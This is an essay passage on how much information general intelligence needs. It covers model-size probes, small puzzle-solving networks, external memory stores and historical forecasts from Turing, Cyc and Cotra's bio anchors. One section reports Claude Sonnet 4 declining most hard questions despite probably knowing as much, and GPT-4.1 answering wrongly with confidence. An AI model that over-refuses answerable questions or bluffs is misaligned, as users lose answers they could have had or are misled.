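| Li's questions | 93 | 0.91 | 1 point |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.90 | less than 1 point |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 30 | 0.71 | 7 points |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 25 | 0.69 | 10 points |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 0.52 | 24 points |

GPQA Diamond depends heavily on reasoning, and small models have improved at it quickly. They have hardly improved on SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, such as when a minor bridge opened, though ten models are too few to prove much. MMLU falls in between. It mostly tests textbook knowledge, which appears repeatedly in training text. That may be the knowledge that matters for many goals, and small models have become better at using it.

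### How far to trust the test

At 9 bits each, the answers to all 1,400 questions would take less than 2 kilobytes, so a model with a few thousand parameters could memorise them. The score therefore reflects a model's size only if knowing these facts is a sign of knowing many other equally obscure ones.

The close fit with size is also partly a result of the test's design. Li kept a question only if its answers fitted the ladder, and dropped about 15 per cent because a smaller model on the ladder had succeeded where a larger one failed. The ladder's sizes also rise by fairly similar multiples, and each tier goes from hard to easy over a different range of sizes, so averaging the tiers produces something close to a straight line. Removing the ladder's models from the calculation doesn't remove their effect on the choice of questions.

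*Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) reported more serious problems in the first version. That version deducted points for wrong answers, but its code raised negative tier scores to zero, although Li's paper said it didn't. This helped small models, which guess more, and distorted the line. Some 131 questions were also ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5, whose size OpenAI hasn't published, from almost 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that he had produced the study in about four days with AI agents, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revision no longer penalises wrong answers and puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

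The finding about time held up much better. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the calculation adjusting for developer and model family, with and without the scoring error, and without the models on the ladder. The monthly gain stayed within 0.004 of zero every time.

### Tiny networks that solve puzzles

If reasoning is compact, very small networks should be able to do some of it. The best-known attempts use ARC, a set of puzzles that Chollet designed to test how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

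Isaac Liao and Albert Gu released CompressARC in March 2025. The system has no training before it is given a puzzle. For each puzzle, it starts with about 76,000 random parameters and spends around 20 minutes searching for a short description of the grids, which also fills in the missing answer. It solved 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles in the first version of ARC, but it can't count, rotate shapes or repeat an operation many times. Its designers built in some knowledge of the puzzles, such as the fact that the order of the examples doesn't matter.

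Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, from October 2025, has about 7 million parameters. It drafts an answer, then improves it by running the same two-layer network repeatedly. It scored 45 per cent on the first version of ARC and 8 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Unlike CompressARC, it trains beforehand on many puzzles, with recoloured and rotated copies of each. It can't read a sentence, and Jolicoeur-Martineau had to train separate networks for Sudoku and mazes.

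Much larger models have since done far better. Google reported in February 2026 that its Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The puzzles require almost no facts about the world, so they should suit a small core better than almost any other test. Large models may do better because they have learned more methods, they do more computing, or knowledge of other things helps even on these puzzles, but we can't tell which from the scores.

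### Keeping facts outside the network

Other researchers have kept the language model but moved facts into a separate database. In December 2021, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind described RETRO, a language model that searches a database of 2 trillion tokens for passages similar to the text it is working on. With 7.5 billion parameters, it predicted a standard collection of text about as well as GPT-3, which had around 25 times as many.

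RETRO reduced the amount of information its network had to store, but not the total stored in the network and database together. The 167 billion parameters it saved could have stored about 42 gigabytes, at 2 bits each. Its database contained around a terabyte of information, assuming about four characters per token and 1 bit per character.

In *Pretraining with Hierarchical Memories* (2025), Pouransari and colleagues at Apple filled the external store with blocks of parameters instead of text. A small main model fetches the block that suits the current topic. With 160 million parameters of its own and 18 million fetched from a bank of 4.6 billion, it performed about as well as an ordinary model more than twice its size. The model needs less fast memory while running, but the bank takes up far more space than the ordinary model would.

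DeepSeek's *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) adds a large table to a language model. The model looks up entries using the last few tokens of the text, so it doesn't have to work out each time that "Diana, Princess of Wales" is one person. A 27-billion-parameter model with the table scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU and 5 points higher on a set of difficult reasoning problems than an ordinary mixture-of-experts model of the same size that used the same amount of computing. When the researchers switched off the table after training, the model's accuracy on trivia questions collapsed, but it still did fairly well on reading comprehension.

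Facts and skills therefore seem partly separable, and a network that memorises less may have more capacity for reasoning, as Karpathy supposed. But the table was part of the model throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show that a network could have learned to reason without the table.

### Knowing what to look up

A system with a library still has to recognise when to use it. Li's results suggest that developers can train models to do this. In the three hardest tiers, GPT-4.1 almost never answered "I don't know", and 98 to 99 per cent of its failures were confident wrong answers, compared with only 3 to 4 per cent for the smaller versions of GPT-5. Too much caution can also lower a model's score. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85 per cent of the questions in tier 5, compared with 15 per cent for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and scored 21.5 points lower overall, though it probably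 stored no fewer facts. A library makes excess caution less harmful, because the system only does an unnecessary search, but it doesn't help a system that is confidently wrong and so never searches.

Familiarity with a subject is a poor guide to when a model should search. On Li's Wikidata questions about the most prominent things, models got the name right 73 per cent of the time but the founding year only 47 per cent of the time. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them mention when it opened.

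The system also has to ask a question that can be answered. "In what year was Putnam founded?" can't be answered unless it's clear which Putnam is meant, and about 12 per cent of Li's harder Wikidata questions originally had this kind of flaw. Then the system has to judge the reply. When Li compared Wikidata's entries on obscure subjects with other websites, about 95 per cent of founding years agreed, but only 25 per cent of company headquarters did. For example, Wikidata still placed the company Roku in Los Gatos years after its move to San Jose in 2019. These percentages come from only about 120 checks. Even so, a system that knows that companies move and that a town's founding date doesn't change can tell which entries to check again.

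Reasoning can't replace a missing fact, though it can help recover one that the model has stored. Li compared 30 models with and without extra thinking before they answered. Thinking raised scores by an average of 2.3 points, mostly in the middle tiers, and the benefit disappeared in tier 7. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points. OpenAI's "Pro" models, which spend longer on each problem, mostly scored about 1 point higher than the standard versions. Each question tests only one fact, so the results don't measure how much a missing fact harms a longer argument.

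Small failures add up over a long argument. If a problem takes 20 steps that each depend on a different fact, a system that finds and uses the right fact 99 per cent of the time completes all 20 steps in about 82 per cent of attempts. At 95 per cent, it succeeds in only about 36 per cent. Looking facts up can also take too long. A person reading a page of a novel relies on thousands of facts about words, objects and people without noticing. If a system had to make 10,000 look-ups, one after another, at half a second each, the page would take well over an hour. The case for storing a fact is stronger the more often it is needed and the less time there is to look it up.

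A system can fail to look up a fact because nothing prompts the search. A doctor who doesn't know that grapefruit can interfere with certain medicines has no reason to ask what a patient ate for breakfast. The core therefore needs at least a rough index of what there is to know and how topics are connected. At 50 bits for each of 10 million topics, the index would take 500 million bits, or about a quarter of the capacity of a core with one billion parameters at 2 bits each. But new topics keep appearing, so the index would have to grow or move partly into the external store, in which case the core would need to be able to search it there.

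## How have forecasts based on information content turned out?

Since 1950, researchers have used the amount of information in a mind to predict when a machine would match a person, how large it would be or what it would cost. Karpathy's billion-parameter cognitive core would fit in 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and home computers have had hard disks that large since the late 1990s. If memory were the main obstacle, somebody might have built a general intelligence by then.

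### Turing's billion digits

Turing (1950) introduced the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes.

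Turing started from estimates that the brain could store between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ bits. He favoured the lower ones and thought that most of that capacity held visual impressions, with only a very small fraction used for higher thinking. He put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ bits. The Manchester computer he used could store about 165,000 bits, but he considered 10⁷ feasible with the techniques of 1950. He also thought that computers probably didn't need to be any faster, because their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

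That left the programming. Turing wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day, so he calculated that about sixty people could do the job in fifty years:

60 people × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits.

This assumes that people write everything in the store and discard nothing. Turing preferred to write a program for a child's mind and then teach it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Most of the 10⁹ bits would then be acquired knowledge, and the starting program could be short. He noted that rewards and punishments alone could convey at most one bit each. At one per second, a billion bits would take 32 years without a break, so the machine would also have to learn from language.

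By 2000, an ordinary home computer could store many times more than Turing had specified, but no program met his standard. Language models began to pass tests of this kind only in the 2020s. Their developers had followed something like his second plan, with a short training program and a lot of text. His storage figure remains untested, because successful models have been much larger than 125 megabytes and a smaller program might do as well.

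### Merkle's hardware

In 1988 Merkle used Landauer's estimate of what people remember, also about 10⁹ bits, to argue that a machine with human skills and abilities might need "little more hardware than we now have", provided we knew how to organise it.

Merkle used the size of a person's memories to estimate the size of a whole machine, but a machine also needs working memory and enough speed to use what it has stored. Landauer had measured neither, and Merkle acknowledged that the estimate left out working memory. Nobody has built a human-level machine from 1988 parts, but this doesn't refute Merkle, because he gave no date and nobody has found the design he had in mind.

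### Cyc

In 1984 the AI researcher Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a database of things too obvious for an encyclopedia to mention, such as that you have to be awake to eat. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, argued that programs learn things close to what they already know. His team therefore planned to enter enough common sense by hand for Cyc to learn the rest by reading. When it would start doing so depended on how much it needed to know first.

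| Year | What Lenat expected Cyc to need | Assertions entered so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 30,000 encyclopedia articles, taking 150 person-years | – |
| 1986 | at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, probably twice that | – |
| about 1990 | 10 to 50 per cent of common sense | 1 million, or 0.1 per cent of common sense |
| 1991 | about 10 million facts | – |
| 1995 | a million axioms | 1 million, after a rewrite |
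| 2001 | 100 million assertions, to know as much as a typical person | 1.5 million |

If a million assertions were 0.1 per cent of common sense, all of common sense would be a billion assertions, and Cyc would have needed 100 to 500 million of them before it could teach itself. The upper figure is 2,000 times the 1986 figure of 250,000 rules, though a rule and an assertion may not be the same size.

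Around 1991, Lenat's team found several estimates that seemed to agree on about a million concepts. The computer scientist Alan Kay multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts each and got 900,000. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, multiplied 200,000 waking hours before the age of 21 by four new concepts an hour and got 800,000. Another estimate was based on the assumption that the brain has a trillion cells, one for each possible link between two concepts, which gives a million concepts.

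The estimates agree less closely than they seem to. Twenty-one years contain only 184,000 hours, including sleep. If we count 16 waking hours a day, Minsky's method gives about 490,000 concepts. The last method gives about 320,000 if we use 10¹¹ neurons instead of a trillion cells. None of these calculations shows how many assertions each concept needs.

Lenat himself called the exact number of assertions a "red herring". Cyc knew about a thousand occupations. It could store a million rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons", or one general rule that people in one occupation rarely belong to another, plus a thousand rules for exceptions such as "surgeons are doctors". Both options capture much the same knowledge, but the first needs about a thousand times as many assertions. A target number of assertions therefore means little unless we also know how general they are.

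Cyc eventually grew to about 30 million assertions, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, according to *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025). It never became the self-teaching system that Lenat had predicted, but it did find commercial uses. *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) describes how it flagged a possible case of insider dealing. An old organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other, and Cyc already contained the assertion that people who sit together usually know each other.

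Cyc may have held as much information as Turing and Landauer thought a mind would need. With a vocabulary of 100,000 concepts, identifying one takes about 17 bits, so an assertion that connects three takes about 50. Thirty million such assertions come to 1.5 × 10⁹ bits, or about 190 megabytes. This is a rough figure, because some assertions are more complex and many can be derived from others. But a system can evidently hold about a billion bits of hand-picked common sense without being generally intelligent.

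Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, defends the project's aim but not necessarily its method. He argues that somebody still has to get machines to represent common sense and reason with it, and that language models lacked it in 2023. GPT-5 has since scored nine of the ten points for general knowledge, which includes common sense, in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. It learned this from text, without anyone writing the axioms first. Lenat had rejected this approach in the 1980s because he thought machines needed common sense before they could learn from language.

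### The price of a brain's storage

By 2015, the cost of storage was no longer a serious objection to human-level AI. AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* (2015) assumed that a brain stores 10 to 100 terabytes and that a terabyte costs about $30. Matching a brain's storage would therefore cost $300 to $3,000, or at most 7 cents an hour if the hardware lasted five years.

These figures are for storage capacity, which was a tiny part of the total cost. Storing Landauer's 125 megabytes of acquired knowledge would have cost less than half a cent, while AI Impacts put the price of matching the brain's computing at $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. It also mentioned other estimates that ranged from $3 to $1 trillion an hour. Knowing the exact price of storage would therefore have been almost no help in forecasting the cost of the whole machine.

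### The genome as a number of parameters

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based the forecast on the computing required, which she estimated in several ways. She called these biological anchors, and one of them used the size of the genome.

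Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that the genome anchor gives a model as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, or about 775 million. The model would also do about as much computing per second as a brain. Training would resemble evolution, which learns whether a change to the genome is useful only after an animal has lived with it for years. Each piece of training data would therefore be several years of experience. The computing needed is

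operations per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points.

Cotra's median for this anchor was about 10³³ operations. For example, 10⁹ data points that each take 10⁸ seconds (about three years) at 10¹⁶ operations per second would give this total. The data points would add up to about three billion years of experience.

The size of the genome makes little difference to the result. In Cotra's model, the number of data points grows as the 0.8th power of the number of parameters. Counting only the tenth of the genome that natural selection maintains would cut the computation about sixfold, and even using Smith's 300 kilobytes would cut it only about 500-fold. Shortening each data point from three years to one second would cut it 100-million-fold. Most of the 10³³ therefore comes from an assumption about how slowly evolution gets feedback rather than from information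 content.

Equating a byte of a starting program with a parameter is also arbitrary, because a parameter mostly holds acquired knowledge. One forum user argued that AI developers play the role of the genome when they choose a network's design and learning method. They tune these choices with small experiments and may train the largest model only once, so they don't need to simulate billions of lifetimes.

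Cotra gave the genome anchor a weight of only 10 per cent, and her combined forecast put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she moved the forecast earlier, to a probability of 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050. She did so because she had lowered her threshold for what counts as transformative, thought that training on short tasks might be enough, and had seen AI improve faster than she expected.

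A commenter on *Two-year update* questioned whether the brain is a good guide to a model's size. Developers can collect more data, whereas a brain can't get twice as much without living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast. Experiments published in 2022 suggested that more data can make up for a smaller network, so a model with far fewer parameters than the brain's size would suggest might still match a person. Another commenter replied that the larger network would still learn faster from new data, which may matter more for general intelligence.

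The biggest error in the forecast was in the rate of progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, discusses a comparison of Cotra's assumptions with later data. She had expected *effective compute*, the amount of computing adjusted for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, mainly because algorithms became three times as efficient each year instead of 1.3 times. Cotra had based the 1.3 figure mostly on one study of image recognition, and had said she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

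Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ operations, so reaching the genome anchor would require a ten-billion-fold increase. That would take 18 years if training compute grew a steady 3.6-fold a year, or less than ten if it grew 10.7-fold a year. Putting the measured rates into a later version of Cotra's model moved its forecast to 2030.

Epoch AI's 2023 "Direct Approach" sets an upper limit on the training required by extrapolating from how language models improve with more computing, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). It doesn't use biology, so it doesn't depend on a guess about how the genome or brain stores information.

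### A mind on a gaming PC

In January 2023 a forum writer argued that there was a 75 per cent chance that a single gaming PC, with one of the best graphics cards then on sale, would be enough to run a human-level intelligence at human speed. The writer defined "human-level" as able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and allowed a few years for people to make the program more efficient after discovering how to build it.

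The writer estimated that about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, holds the kind of knowledge found in language models, such as grammar and celebrity gossip. Based on a comparison with those models, this knowledge might compress to 10¹⁰ bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10¹¹ bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. Storing 100 bits a second for 25 years gives a similar total, though that rate is 50 times Landauer's. The graphics card could read 1,000 gigabytes a second, enough to go through all of a person's knowledge about 100 times a second. People probably use only a small part of their knowledge at once, since they often need a hint to recall something.

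One critic objected that compressing the brain's knowledge this much might make it much slower to use. The writer replied that GPT-3, which stores knowledge compactly, seemed to need only about a tenth as much computing per "thought" as the parts of the brain that do similar work. The comparison is loose because nobody knows how much human thinking one step of GPT-3 corresponds to.

In 2024 the writer raised the memory limit to 100 gigabytes, partly because of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The writer also admitted confusing useful knowledge with the capacity needed to acquire it. A learner may need spare capacity to keep track of many possible explanations, most of which turn out to be wrong. But the writer still thought a gaming PC would probably be enough.

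With today's methods, the 16 gigabytes of memory the writer assumed for the card would not be enough. At 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, storing 10¹¹ bits would take 50 billion parameters, or 50 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. The revised limit would take 400 gigabytes. The claim therefore depends on people finding a more compact way to store knowledge or letting the system look more of it up. The forecast cannot be scored yet, because it applies only some years after such a system exists.

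### Why enough storage doesn't give a date

A general intelligence needs storage, a learning method, data and computing time, so nobody can build one until all four are available. Storage became available early. In 1988, a computer that performed ten million operations a second would have needed over 300 million years to train GPT-3, even with a disk large enough to hold the result. Its owner would also have lacked the underlying design, which researchers published in 2017, and the huge collections of digital text that came with the internet.

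Size and ability are also only loosely connected in today's models. The largest open model in Bojie Li's tests has 1.6 trillion parameters, which at 2 bits each could hold 400 gigabytes of knowledge, about 3,000 times Turing's figure. But such a model covers far more subjects than any one person knows, so we can't infer from its size how much knowledge it takes to match a person. Developers rarely publish the sizes of their leading closed models.

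The evaluation organisation METR measures an AI system's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long people take to do them. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that by early 2026, AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds, were progressing through those that take hours, and had almost reached those that take a full day. Some of this progress may have come from larger models, but models also improve without growing, as Li found with graduate-level science questions.

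Even a measured time horizon depends on the success rate required. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on some software tasks that take people years or even decades. These tasks need few new ideas, and their results are easy to check. For 90 per cent reliability, it expected a horizon of only hours or days. The same system, with the same number of bits in memory, can therefore be far above human level by one standard and well below it by another.

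### What a size can rule out

An information estimate can still show that a task is not impossibly large. By AI Impacts' figures, a claim in 2015 that a machine could never store as much as a brain would have been wrong, even if a brain stores 100 terabytes. *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends Cotra's method on similar grounds, while accepting most of the specific criticisms. An upper limit on the work required can be useful even if it is far too high to predict a date.

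An estimate of how much information a goal requires can also show that a machine is too small. Yudkowsky once suggested that a superintelligence could probably fit human-level intelligence onto a 286, a computer chip from 1982. The chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, so no program could make it recall 125 megabytes of incompressible facts without looking anything up. This argument doesn't rule out the 286 if the system can search a disk or a library, or if the goal requires few enough facts to fit in memory. The chip might still be too slow, since processing live video alone could take more operations per second than it can perform.

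The same reasoning gives a minimum time for learning. A system that must acquire S bits that it can't derive, through a channel that carries r bits a second, needs at least S/r seconds. This calculation could have exposed a problem with Lenat's plans. By 1995, his team had entered a million assertions into Cyc in about 100 person-years, or 10,000 per person per year. At that rate, the 100 million assertions he thought would match a typical person's knowledge would take 10,000 person-years, or 200 years for a staff of fifty. He planned to reach that number by 2007 with thousands of volunteers on the internet, but Cyc still had only about 30 million assertions in 2022.
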